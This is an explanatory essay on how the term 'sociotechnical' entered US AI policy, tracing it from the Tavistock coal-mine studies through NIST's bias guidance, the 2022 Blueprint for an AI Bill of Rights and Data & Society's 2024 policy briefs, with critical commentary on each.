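# The word "sociotechnical" in US AI policy: the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and Data &amp; Society's explainers

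## What "sociotechnical" means and how it reached the White House

"Sociotechnical" is a social-science term for treating a technology and its social setting as one system, whose results neither part explains alone. Researchers studying British coal mines coined it around 1950, and for decades it was used mainly by specialists in management, computing and the sociology of science. It entered US policy on artificial intelligence in the early 2020s, partly through the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), where the sociologist Alondra Nelson led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding white paper of October 2022. Data & Society, an independent research institute, promoted the term in policy briefs, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary standards, used it in guidance on biased AI. The word later came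 to signal a position in a debate over whether AI policy should start with the model, with hostile states and criminals, or with the institutions that use AI.

### The coal-mine study

The term came from the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London. In 1949 the institute was looking for working practices that could raise productivity in postwar industry without much new capital. Coal was Britain's chief source of power, and the newly nationalised mines were doing badly. In his founder's account, *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) wrote that output failed to keep pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%.

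Before mechanisation, small groups of miners ran the whole cycle of getting coal. Mechanised "longwall" working opened up a long coal face and spread the cycle over three shifts, one to extract the coal and two to prepare the face and move the equipment. Each man now had a single task, and supervisors coordinated the work, often by coercion. On the Tavistock reading, the machines' results were disappointing because longwall working had broken up the groups through which miners organised themselves.

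The researchers reached that view after seeing an exception. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and saw men working a new seam, the Haighmoor, where better roof control allowed a shorter face. With union support, the men had proposed their own arrangements, in which largely self-governing groups swapped roles and shifts and needed little supervision. Absenteeism was low, accidents were rare and productivity was high. The regional board of the National Coal Board, the state body that ran the mines, nevertheless stopped the research. Its members held that such groups could never work on a longwall face, and according to Trist they also feared the shift in power the groups would bring.

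In Durham, the only coalfield that agreed to further study, the team found groups of 40 to 50 men who organised a conventional longwall cycle themselves. Compared with a face that had the same conditions, equipment and type of workforce, and differed only in how the men organised the work, output was 25% higher and costs were lower. Accidents, sickness and absence fell by half. This is one matched comparison, reported by a man who helped to run the study, so the 25% is a weak general estimate. But the comparison held the machinery fixed, as the argument required.

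These cases led Trist and his colleagues to see a workplace as a combination of people and equipment. In their view, economic performance and job satisfaction were outcomes that depended on the "goodness of fit" between the people and the equipment.

A simpler version of this story now circulates in AI policy. Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a 2024 brief from Data & Society, describe a mine owner who brought in the Tavistock researchers to find out why his new machines were underperforming. Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues (2025) repeat the detail in *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance*. In Trist's history, the state owned the mines, and miners and a local manager, not consultants, had already found the remedy. The people above them did not want it to spread. Something similar happened in India, where a Tavistock researcher helped a textile mill in Ahmedabad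 reorganise its looms around groups of workers. Results beat expectations, but other mills did not follow. The leader of the textile union told Trist that their owners did not want to share power.

### What the word adds

Chen and Metcalf distinguish their claim from the truism that technology affects society. In the truism, the two are separate things that sometimes interact, whereas a sociotechnical analysis starts from the working combination and looks there for the causes of success or failure. At Durham, how much coal the equipment produced depended on who ran it and under what arrangement. An engineer therefore couldn't rate the machine separately and add that score to a manager's rating of the men, as would be possible if machine and workforce merely influenced each other.

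Chen and Metcalf treat technical testing as necessary for finding out whether code works, whether it runs reliably in the laboratory and whether it meets a customer's specification. But they argue that these tests do not show what will happen once a particular agency or employer starts using the system.

It is hard to say where a sociotechnical system ends. Trist distinguished three levels: the work group, the whole organisation, and society at large, where he counted even the mass media as socio-technical. His colleague Fred Emery wanted to keep the term for organisations that depend directly on their equipment for what they produce. AI policy mostly uses the word at the level of society, where nobody can run the kind of matched coal face comparison that first supported the concept.

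Chen and Metcalf also trace two lines of descent for the word. In management theory, and later in information systems and the study of human-computer interaction, "socio-technical" (usually with the hyphen) kept its Tavistock sense of fitting an organisation and its tools to each other. Scholars in science and technology studies, which examines how scientific knowledge and machines come to take the form they do, picked the word up later and usually dropped the hyphen. Wiebe Bijker used the history of the bicycle to show how social expectations, especially about women riders, helped decide which designs survived. Sheila Jasanoff wrote of "sociotechnical imaginaries", the visions of a good technological future around which nations organise policy. Researchers in the first tradition study how well the social and the technical fit together, while those in the second doubt that the two were ever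 separate, even in the laboratory. Data & Society's researchers mostly trained in the second tradition and leave out the hyphen, though Chen and Metcalf still distinguish between a system before and after deployment because regulators need that distinction.

The term has two origins and many new users, and its meaning has drifted. Mehrotra and colleagues searched three academic databases in October 2024 and retrieved 1,525 articles for a review of how writers on AI use it. In their early results, some writers mean the relation between technology and the people who use it, others its relation to values, and others its relation to institutions. Some use the word mainly to make a technical product look responsible.

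People later contrasted "sociotechnical" with technical AI safety and AI security. Technical AI safety is work to prevent harm by changing or testing the model itself, for example through training, evaluation and safeguards. AI security is a policy framing centred on misuse, cyberattack, weapons, the theft of models and rivalry between states. Neither definition excludes a sociotechnical view. A safety researcher can test a model in the setting where people will use it, and theft of a model usually involves an organisation's habits as well as its software. The disagreement is about emphasis and responsibility. Chen and Metcalf accept that correcting datasets, fine-tuning models and hunting for vulnerabilities are necessary, but object when responsibility ends there.

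### Nelson at OSTP

OSTP advises the President on science and technology and coordinates policy across federal agencies. Its influence varies with the administration. In the University of Virginia's *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson*, Nelson recalled that about 150 people had worked there under President Obama and only 30 remained when the Biden administration arrived. Biden rebuilt the office and made its director, the geneticist Eric Lander, the first to hold a seat in the cabinet.

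On 15 January 2021, Biden announced Nelson's appointment to a new post, deputy director for science and society, Scientific American reported. She had studied race and inequality in science, medicine and technology, and was president of the Social Science Research Council, a national non-profit. At the ceremony the next day, according to the reporter's paraphrase in VentureBeat's *Incoming White House science and technology leader on AI, diversity, and society* (2021), she described science as a social phenomenon that reflects people, their relationships and their institutions, and said it therefore mattered who took part in developing a technology such as AI. This is close to what science and technology studies teaches, but "sociotechnical" also covers what happens after a technology is built.

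That autumn, Lander and Nelson (2021) proposed a bill of rights in *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, published in WIRED on 8 October. They compared the project to the first ten amendments to the US Constitution. They argued that Americans had adopted those amendments to guard against the powerful government they had just created, and now needed protection from powerful technologies. They suggested rights to know when AI influences a decision affecting one's civil rights, to be free of AI that nobody has carefully audited, to be free of pervasive surveillance, and to have recourse when an algorithm does harm.

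Several of Lander and Nelson's examples are sociotechnical, though they don't use the word. One is software that recommends medical support for the groups who use hospitals most, when other groups need it more. Such a program may predict hospital use well and still cause harm, because access to hospitals is unequal and someone has treated use as a measure of need. However, the causes they name are problems in development: unsuitable data, incomplete audits, and teams too uniform to foresee trouble. Their suggested remedies extend beyond developers. Federal agencies might refuse to buy technology that violates the rights, contractors might have to comply with them, and legislators might fill the gaps. Lander and Nelson also asked for evidence from people affected by these technologies, including workers with employer-issued fitness trackers and teachers using software that supposedly detects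 inattentive students.

Two weeks later, Nelson explained the motive at a Brookings Institution event, *Creating a Tech Equity Agenda to Advance American Democracy* (2021). She described a "gap between our values and our technology" and tools that arrive without regard for their downstream consequences. She said government would be only a co-author of the bill of rights. After leaving office, she gave the University of Virginia audience a more bureaucratic account of its origin. Obama's OSTP had published papers on big data and AI, and Trump's administration had issued guidance that AI should respect democratic values. Her office wanted to work out what such statements required in practice.

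The WIRED article and her remarks at Brookings express the idea in plainer words, without using "sociotechnical". So does an interview she gave that autumn, *Science and Technology Now Sit in the Center of Every Policy*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*. In it, she argued that policymaking always has a social and historical side and wanted science policy to attend to the "social ecosystem it sits in". These three texts come from one season and were for general readers or a policy audience, so they cannot show that she avoided the word throughout her time in government. In November 2021 she also lectured at *A New Roadmap for Science and Society* (2021), held by Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, where the audience would not have needed a definition.

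### NIST's guidance on bias

Another federal agency, NIST, used the word before the Blueprint appeared. In March 2022 it published *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) as Special Publication 1270. According to FedScoop's *NIST takes socio-technical approach to AI bias en route to management standard*, the publication was the first NIST document to treat AI systems consistently as "socio-technical", spelled with a hyphen.

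Schwartz and colleagues thought that efforts against AI bias had concentrated on datasets and algorithms, and they sorted bias into three categories to show what this missed:

- Systemic bias comes from the procedures of institutions that favour some groups over others. It needs no prejudiced individual, only a majority following existing rules.
- Statistical and computational bias comes from errors such as training a model on a sample that does not represent the population.
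- Human bias comes from mental shortcuts, as when people look for evidence that confirms what they already think or rely too heavily on an automated answer.

The categories matter because a remedy for one can leave the others in place. The clearest example in the document comes from disability law. An employer can test a hiring assessment, find that disabled and non-disabled applicants score equally well as groups, and still lose a qualified person whose disability prevents them from completing the test as designed. Equalising the group scores does not help that applicant, but a different procedure might.

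Adding a human reviewer does not solve the problem either, because the reviewer has biases too. Apostol Vassilev, a co-author, told FedScoop that nobody seemed to know whether the biases of person and machine weaken or amplify each other. As in Durham, the answer depends on the pairing, and testing the software alone will not reveal it.

The glossary defines "socio-technical" as a term for "how humans interact with technology within the broader societal context", which comes close to the truism that Chen and Metcalf reject. In the main text, Schwartz and colleagues ask for more, including deciding at the outset whether a given problem calls for technology at all. They acknowledge that the tools for this hardly existed, that socio-technical approaches to AI were still "an emerging area", and that finding ways to measure the social factors would take many disciplines. The guidance was voluntary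 and set no legal standard, so an agency or company could still check only its data and its algorithm.

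## The 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* on 4 October 2022. The word "sociotechnical" occurs only nine times in its 73 pages, and never in the foreword, the statement of principles or the endnotes. All nine uses are in the technical companion, the longer second part that turns the principles into expectations and examples. The companion's introduction mentions "practical technical and sociotechnical approaches to protecting rights, opportunities, and access", and nearly the same phrase recurs six times as a standard line above the real-life examples. The other two uses are in a description of NIST's report on bias and in the name of a panellist's laboratory.

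The Blueprint defines nine terms, from "algorithmic discrimination" to "underserved communities", but not "sociotechnical". Chen and Metcalf cite this omission as an example from official policy, and guess that the drafters wanted to advance sociotechnical principles rather than a definition. Chen and Metcalf were sympathetic outsiders with some connection to the document, since OSTP met Data & Society while preparing it and its endnotes cite a report that Metcalf co-wrote. Still, their guess fits the intended readers, who would have had little use for a term from the sociology of science. In their statement for the launch, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer suggested that parents could use the Blueprint to question school administrators and that workers could use it to argue for better conditions.

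Chen (2024), in *Why AI Policy Needs a Sociotechnical Perspective*, later named the Blueprint as one of the most notable government efforts to reflect the approach. The Blueprint uses "sociotechnical" nine times without defining it, so Chen's claim has to be judged by what OSTP asked people to do.

### A year of consultation

OSTP spent a year drafting the Blueprint. It co-hosted six panel discussions, on subjects from consumer rights to healthcare, and opened an email address for comments. It also met companies and campaign groups, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a resource centre for warehouse workers. A formal request for information drew 130 responses, and more than 300 people attended two listening sessions. However, the request and the sessions concerned biometric technologies such as facial recognition, which are a small part of what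 the Blueprint covers.

Some of the panellists' comments were recognisably sociotechnical. Those on the criminal justice panel thought that an effective plan for public safety might or might not include technology, and wanted communities to have a say, and be paid for it, before anyone built it. Panellists on work, housing and education described tools that shift the burden of oversight from employers to workers and from landlords to tenants. The companion calls for early consultation with affected communities but does not mention payment. OSTP wrote that the public "played a central role" in shaping the document, but this is hard to check because its summaries do not link any provision to a particular comment.

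### The idea without the word

The Blueprint has five short principles. Systems should be safe and effective, and algorithms should not discriminate. People should have built-in privacy protections and a say in how others use their data. They should know when an automated system is in use and why it affects them as it does. They should also be able to opt out, where appropriate, and reach a person who can fix problems. An engineer who thought only about the model could agree with most of these principles.

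For each principle, the companion explains why it matters, sets out what people should expect of automated systems, and gives examples from practice. The line about "sociotechnical approaches" appears above the examples. The idea is easier to find in the expectations, although they never use the word.

The Blueprint's principles apply to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services, so a simple formula used to decide who receives home care is in scope. OSTP did not try to define AI, reasoning that technical definitions change quickly and that less sophisticated tools can do the same harm.

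The Blueprint sets its scope by effect, which is compatible with the truism that technology affects society, but its definition of an automated system goes further. It defines such a system as one that uses computation "as whole or part of a system", and it calls for organisations to report how the system fits into their business processes, including "any human-run procedures that form a part of the system". This definition makes staff part of the system, as the miners were at Durham.

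Under the Blueprint, tests before deployment should cover the human operators and reviewers as well as the software, in conditions as close as possible to those of actual use. A new test may be needed if two sites differ materially. The organisation should then compare the results with those of its existing procedures, and treat existing human performance as the minimum for as long as it uses the system. Even a flawed algorithm may do better in this comparison than the process it replaces.

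One of OSTP's examples shows why the operators matter. Hundreds of hospitals installed a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An independent study found that the model performed worse than its designer claimed and that its false alarms caused "alert fatigue". False alarms can be counted in a laboratory, but how they affect nurses' attention depends on conditions in the ward.

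The Blueprint says that, after testing, an organisation should be free not to deploy a system, or to withdraw one already in use. A team that may only adjust the model cannot act if it finds that the problem lies elsewhere. NIST had likewise asked, in its guidance on bias, whether a problem called for technology at all. The Blueprint is less definite about when to stop using a system. If a system unintentionally endangers people, nobody should use it until the risk has been reduced. If an organisation cannot adequately reduce a discriminatory effect, it should "reconsider" using the system, which leaves the decision to the organisation that wanted to use it.

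OSTP also wanted assessors to look for harm to communities as well as to individuals, because the full extent of an effect may be easiest to see across a neighbourhood or a tribe. One of its examples is an algorithm that repeatedly sent police to areas they already visited, even when crime was higher elsewhere. The algorithm learned from arrests, and arrests happened where it had sent the police. Any single patrol might look reasonable, but the pattern appears only when someone compares neighbourhoods. The companion lists statistical measures for disparities between demographic groups but offers nothing as specific for neighbourhoods.

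The principle on human alternatives covers institutions in the most detail. In one example, a hospital denied a patient pain medication because its software had confused her records with her dog's. She tracked down the explanation, but reaching a person did not help because her doctors were afraid to override the system.

OSTP asked organisations to train human reviewers against automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's answer. When a reviewer overrules a decision, the organisation should correct the record throughout the system and reverse the effects of the error. It should also check that people who have trouble with the automated system can use the human alternative, and publish average and maximum waiting times. These steps depend on staffing and management, and improving the model would not achieve them. OSTP did not estimate their cost.

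### The healthcare-cost algorithm

The Blueprint's best-measured example is an algorithm that used the predicted cost of patients' care as a proxy for how much care they needed. The evidence comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published in *Science* in 2019. Obermeyer later sat on OSTP's healthcare panel.

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use software to find the patients likely to benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. The researchers studied one of them at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical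 costs the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

The researchers' main test was calibration. For a risk score R and a later outcome Y, the test asks whether

E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

In words, Black and White patients with the same score should go on to have the same outcome on average. The result depends on what Y stands for, as these figures from Obermeyer and colleagues show:

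| Outcome at the same risk score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Costs, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Costs, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm predicted cost almost equally well for both groups, but it failed as a measure of illness because Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Since all the patients had insurance, the researchers looked to other barriers to explain the gap, including transport, work, child care, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. Because the algorithm predicted spending accurately, its scores reproduced the effects of those barriers.

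A test of predictive accuracy would not have revealed this, even if run separately for each race. Nor would a headcount, because Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those the algorithm selected automatically, so they looked over-represented. To estimate their share without the bias, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share rose to 46.5%.

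The Blueprint's list of disparity tests includes parity between groups and calibration, but an assessor who took cost as the outcome could have run both and cleared the algorithm. A less conspicuous provision is the useful one here, because it asks developers to examine the "validity of the predicted outcome or label", meaning whether the software predicts what they care about.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* goes further, arguing that both cost as a measure and the model itself would have passed conventional checks of validity. That is true if the checks test how well cost measures the use of care, but testing how well it measures need would have revealed the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues found it with ordinary hospital records and standard statistics. Part of the remedy was also technical. They trained new models on the same data to predict different things.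 Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in a model that predicted total cost, and 26.7% in one that predicted active chronic conditions. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

The case shows that choosing the right technical test requires knowing how unequal access leads to unequal bills. It does not show that technical testing is powerless, though a better label would not make access more equal.

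Human judgement did not fix the problem either. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference well within chance. If it had chosen those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of risk, the figure would have been 26.9%. These results come from one hospital, but they suggest that asking what an algorithm predicts can matter more than adding a person to check its output.

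### Objections and replies

Civil rights and privacy groups mostly welcomed the Blueprint. Data & Society's *How to Read the White House's Blueprint* (Haven, 2022) called it a major step towards Nelson's vision. The most common complaint was that nobody had to follow it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy states on the document's second page that it is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". Theodora Lau, co-founder of the firm Unconventional Ventures, compared such a document to "a toothless tiger", as quoted in The Nexus of Privacy's round-up of reactions, *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* (2022). WIRED, which had published Lander and Nelson's proposal a year earlier, also called the Blueprint toothless against large technology companies.

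OSTP cannot write laws, so it had little power to make the Blueprint enforceable. The Blueprint's supporters could point to more than a dozen federal agency actions that the White House listed alongside it. For example, the Department of Labor was stepping up enforcement of rules that require employers to report some surveillance of workers, and the administration promised new guidance on buying AI. President Biden's later executive order on AI also built on the Blueprint, according to *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2024). This is a fair reply regarding the government's own conduct, but the Blueprint gave private companies no new duties beyond existing ones, such as telling people why they were refused credit. It did not require the government to refuse to buy certain products or to pass new laws, as Lander and Nelson had suggested, and OSTP took no position on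 pending bills.

Critics also objected to the Blueprint's treatment of the police and the security services. OSTP wrote that the principles do not limit government agencies' lawful activities, including law enforcement and intelligence work, and that police may need to withhold notice to protect their sources. The Nexus of Privacy reported that ReNika Moore of the ACLU said there should be "no loopholes or carve-outs". The justice organisation Upturn worried that the disclaimer implied weaker rules. Other critics thought OSTP's warnings against "continuous" and "unchecked" surveillance made other surveillance seem normal.

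OSTP answered that courts and existing civil liberties rules still applied, and that defence and intelligence agencies had their own ethical principles for AI. It also cited a 2020 executive order on the government's use of AI, but that order excludes national security and defence. The critics' case is stronger, because several of the Blueprint's own examples of harm come from policing, including wrongful arrests after faulty face matches and a watch list whose workings police kept secret. A sociotechnical account would focus on the institution using such tools, but here the drafters gave that institution more discretion.

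The US Chamber of Commerce voiced "concerns" within days, as The Nexus of Privacy noted, and industry critics complained that the Blueprint covered too much. Its list of examples runs from credit scoring and plagiarism detectors to traffic lights and controls for the electrical grid. But the Blueprint excludes background infrastructure such as web hosting, and calls for safeguards proportionate to the possible harm. It also limits the principles to systems with a potentially "meaningful" impact, though it does not say how large that impact must be. A definition tied to machine learning would have been easier for companies to apply, but it would also have let an employer or agency escape the principles by using a simpler tool.

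In early 2023, House Republicans charged that the Blueprint conflicted with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that Congress had ordered and NIST published that January. Nelson answered that the two were complementary. She was right on the sociotechnical point, since NIST's framework calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical in nature", a line that Chen and Metcalf quote. The Blueprint's companion had also described the coming framework approvingly. But OSTP began with what the public should be able to expect, while NIST began with how organisations should manage risk, and OSTP's principles also covered systems that used no AI. Companies looking for a single source of federal guidance now had two non-binding documents with different scopes and vocabularies.

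## Data & Society's explainers for policymakers

By the spring of 2024, federal agencies, AI companies and campaigners were using the word "sociotechnical", often loosely. That May, Data & Society published two briefs for policymakers. In the explainer *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf set out what the word should mean. In *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, Oduro and Kneese argued that governments should hire people trained to put the idea into practice.

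The institute had close ties to the Blueprint. Nelson sat on its board from 2016 until she joined the Biden administration in 2021, and has since served as an advisor, according to Data & Society's profile *Alondra Nelson*. OSTP met with the institute during the Blueprint consultations. Sorelle Friedler, who signed the launch statement with Nelson, later co-wrote several of the institute's policy papers, including a response to OSTP's request for comments on national AI priorities, according to Data & Society's *Policy Engagement* (2024). Seth Lazar, Nelson's co-author on an editorial about AI safety, commented on a draft of the explainer. When Chen, the institute's policy director, praised the Blueprint as a sociotechnical document, he was praising a former board member's work, so his approval is not independent evidence, though his arguments can still be judged on their merits.

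### The complaint about loose use

Chen and Metcalf thought "sociotechnical" might be among the most misunderstood terms in AI policy. Some officials left it undefined, as OSTP had in the Blueprint. Others defined it as the interaction between technology and society, which Chen and Metcalf called "accurate, if banal". Companies also used the term, and the explainer cites research pages at Microsoft and Google and OpenAI's 2023 announcement of Superalignment, its project on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Chen and Metcalf also suspected that some technologists used the word to treat hard social questions as somebody else's job, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning.

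Data & Society worried that vague language hid what a sociotechnical approach could do for a policymaker, but it didn't want to rule on correct usage. It described the approach as "an empirical method to observe how technologies operate in a broader context". In its cases, researchers go where people use a system, find out what they do with it, and look there for the reasons it works or fails.

Chen and Metcalf concluded from this that responsibility continues after a developer releases a product. They argued that developers, the organisations that deploy their systems, and regulators should all answer for how a system fits into institutions, changes them and sometimes harms people. They also questioned the belief that lawmakers exist to protect innovation from regulation.

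Observation alone does not establish who is accountable. If a researcher finds that a hospital's staffing decided whether a diagnostic tool worked, the finding shows that staffing was a cause, but not whether the vendor should have anticipated the problem or the hospital should have fixed it. A vendor could even cite the research to blame the hospital. Chen and Metcalf avoid that outcome by holding everyone involved accountable. This rule is sensible, since developers can often foresee how customers will use a product, but it is a judgment about duty that Chen and Metcalf add to the evidence.

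Legislators have sometimes declined to adopt the word "sociotechnical". Chen and Metcalf cite the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, in which two committees of the European Parliament proposed that AI standards take account of the technology's "democratic and sociotechnical aspects". The proposal failed, and the final law refers to technical standards.

### Three questions and their cases

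The explainer gives policymakers three questions to ask about any AI system, each with a case. Two cases come from Data & Society's earlier research and one from newspaper reporting.

To show why policymakers should ask what systems surround a technology, Chen and Metcalf use Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning program at Duke University Hospital that helps clinicians identify and treat sepsis. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins published a study of it through Data & Society in 2020. The program's designers had modelled physicians' diagnostic skill but had not considered that nurses and medical technicians would do most of the work of operating the program and interpreting its output. Sepsis Watch disrupted workflows, changed hierarchies and broke unspoken rules about who tells whom what to do. Nurses and other staff found new ways to communicate and get round the disruption, and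 Elish and Watkins called this work "repair". Chen and Metcalf conclude that the hospital had to train and involve other staff as well as doctors to make the program work.

False alarms wore out the staff in the Blueprint's sepsis example, whereas at Duke the staff's work made the tool usable. A hospital choosing between two such products would want to know their error rates, who would answer the alerts, and whether those people had time. However, Chen and Metcalf give no figures for patients' outcomes and no comparison with a ward where nurses did less, so the Duke case doesn't show how much the staff's work mattered. The coal-face study at Durham did include such a comparison.

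They use home care to illustrate the question of what problem a technology can actually solve. In 2016 Congress required home health aides funded by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to use electronic visit verification, an app that tracks an aide's location and makes the aide log each activity. Vendors promised to save time for home care agencies short of cash, and many federal policymakers wanted to reduce fraud. Congress also said the system should be "minimally burdensome", but federal agencies gave the states little guidance, and states adopted intrusive rules and designs.

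Chen and Metcalf rely here on a 2021 report by their colleague Alexandra Mateescu. Much of what an aide does cannot be divided into tasks and timed. The software also assumed a central manager, so it was a poor fit for "self-directed" programmes, which give people more control over the care they receive. Aides felt watched, some felt treated as criminals, and they struggled with poorly maintained software. According to Chen and Metcalf, the app was meant to improve care but made it worse. They think legislators should have studied how aides worked, asked Medicaid beneficiaries what they needed, and considered whether a surveillance app was appropriate at all.

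The account is persuasive about the burden on aides. It is less persuasive as a judgment of the policy, because it doesn't estimate how much fraud the app prevented, and many of the policy's supporters cared about fraud. It is also unclear how much of the trouble came from tracking aides at all and how much from the way states did it. A state that consulted aides and bought better software might have done less harm. But testing the app's location readings would not have uncovered any of these problems, and Chen and Metcalf's argument depends on that point.

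Chen and Metcalf use a safety measure for GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, to show why it matters to ask about power inequalities. OpenAI wanted to stop the model from producing toxic language, so it built tools to recognise and remove such text. The tools needed examples that people had already labelled, so OpenAI hired an outsourcing firm in Kenya, whose workers read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and racist hate speech. Some of the material was illegal under US law. Citing a Wall Street Journal report of July 2023, Chen and Metcalf argue that the company spared its users this material by exposing poorly paid workers to it instead.

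An evaluation of GPT-3's output would have shown the filter's benefit but not the harm to the people who built it, because they were not users. The case is a good example of harm that a test of the model will miss, but it does not show that building a filter must harm workers. Higher pay, shorter shifts or psychological support might have reduced the harm without removing the filter. Chen and Metcalf also assume that conditions can improve, since their proposed remedies include union organising and enforcement of labour law.

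Outside Kenya, AI companies also relied on workers with little bargaining power. Posada (2026), in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, draws on interviews with 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela, along with web traffic and the instructions workers received. He argues that generative AI depends on existing social inequalities and on differences in power between countries. His interviews cannot show how common the worst conditions are, but they make it harder to treat the Kenyan contract as one company's mistake.

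### The recommendations and the Senate roadmap

The explainer has a two-page companion, *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions*, for readers who want to know what to do. In it, Chen and Metcalf give three recommendations for each question.

| Question | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| What are the systems around the technology? | Keep evaluating AI in real use, as well as auditing it technically. Fund research on its economic, environmental, social and political effects. Count scholars who study social life as part of the "AI workforce". |
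| What is the problem this technology can actually solve? | Stop using AI that has not been effective in practice. Ban it where the stakes are too high, whatever its accuracy, for example in benefits decisions and criminal justice. Require a human appeal when it fails. |
| What power inequalities are at play? | Give workers more say over workplace technology, and act against employers who unlawfully obstruct organising or use surveillance that deters it. Limit data collection, with bans in high-risk cases such as mass biometric surveillance. Require transparency and explanations. |

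OSTP had already asked for several of these things in the Blueprint, including monitoring of systems in use and a human alternative. The bans go further because the government would make some decisions that OSTP had left to the organisation using the system.

Chen soon applied the argument to Congress. On 15 May 2024, the day Oduro and Kneese's brief came out, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues announced a roadmap for AI legislation. Almost all civil society groups disliked it, mostly for what it left out on civil rights and for the power it might give to large companies. Two weeks later, Chen objected for a different reason, writing that the senators had treated AI as an engineering breakthrough to protect and so had looked for its risks in the wrong place.

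The roadmap encouraged Senate committees to consider a risk regime based on the capabilities of AI systems, taking into account specifications such as computing power and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). It also recommended security standards, commercial audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Chen did not object to these measures, but he argued that ordinary technology can do as much harm as the most advanced. Electronic visit verification is an example, since a regulator who sorted systems by computing power would have overlooked a location-tracking app.

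He also noted that the senators wanted AI to improve healthcare but paid little attention to the healthcare workers who have to fit new tools into a hospital's routines, as the nurses did at Duke. He thought the senators had been too quick to assume that AI would displace workers and that retraining was the answer. In his view, they would have done better to improve conditions for people already working under algorithmic management and surveillance. That advice may have looked stronger in 2024 than it does now. AI agents have since become able to do software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and a legislator can reasonably worry about both lost jobs and bad working conditions.

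### Hiring, procurement and standards

Oduro and Kneese addressed the federal government's lack of staff who could do this kind of analysis. The Biden administration was then recruiting AI specialists through the National AI Talent Surge. Oduro and Kneese wanted it to hire from the humanities and social sciences too, including people with no technical training, and to have them run public participation as well as research. They also asked agencies to make vendors show they had done a sociotechnical evaluation before selling to the government. They wanted social scientists to help write all guidelines and standards for assessing AI, including those of the AI Safety Institute at NIST.

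The procurement proposal is the strongest because an agency that cannot regulate a company can still refuse to buy from it, as Lander and Nelson suggested in 2021. But Oduro and Kneese do not specify what a vendor would have to submit, and a company might meet a loosely worded requirement with a few interviews and a report.

Their main example of a failure that engineers miss comes from self-driving cars. They cite a paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe on federal investigations of two crashes during tests on public roads. Oduro and Kneese say both vehicles had appropriate technical safety measures, and the crashes happened because human operators rarely used them or hesitated to. An inspector who checked only whether the safety functions worked would have passed both vehicles.

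The example supports testing the operator and the vehicle together, but it is less clear that it supports hiring from the humanities. People may hesitate to use a control because it is badly designed, and engineers who specialise in human factors study such problems. Oduro and Kneese themselves note that safety engineering has long included the social side of a system.

The explainers have better examples of what social scientists would add. Large audits, supported by the Department of Housing and Urban Development and carried out with community organisations, revealed that sellers and landlords treated Black buyers and tenants unfairly. Researchers could use similar methods on the algorithms that now help screen tenants. Researchers at the University of Washington recorded their own use of generative AI for several months to see how accessible it was, and found subtle prejudice against disabled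 people in some of its output. This approach suits a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all its uses in advance and test each one.

Data & Society employs the kinds of researchers it wants agencies to hire, so the evidence that they improve results deserves a close look. Oduro and Kneese write that early research has shown significantly better outcomes when developers use sociotechnical approaches. They cite a chapter on the ethics of handing tasks from people to machines, Safiya Umoja Noble's book on racism in search engines, and Karen Levy's book on the surveillance of truck drivers. Such works can explain how harm arises, but they do not compare projects that used social scientists with projects that did not, as the claim requires. Oduro and Kneese take their definition of sociotechnical research from the National AI Advisory Committee, a federal advisory body on which Data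 & Society's director, Janet Haven, sat.

### A method or a set of values?

The companion's recommendations are somewhat hard to reconcile with the claim to be an empirical method. One is that governments should stop using AI that fails to prove effective in practice. Evidence could settle whether any given system meets that test. The next is to ban AI from benefits decisions and criminal justice "regardless of technical accuracy". Better accuracy would not lift this ban, so its supporters must think something else matters more. They may believe that a person should answer for a decision to cut off someone's income, or that the poor should not bear the risk of an experiment. Researchers can inform such judgements, but they cannot reach them just by observing a benefits office.

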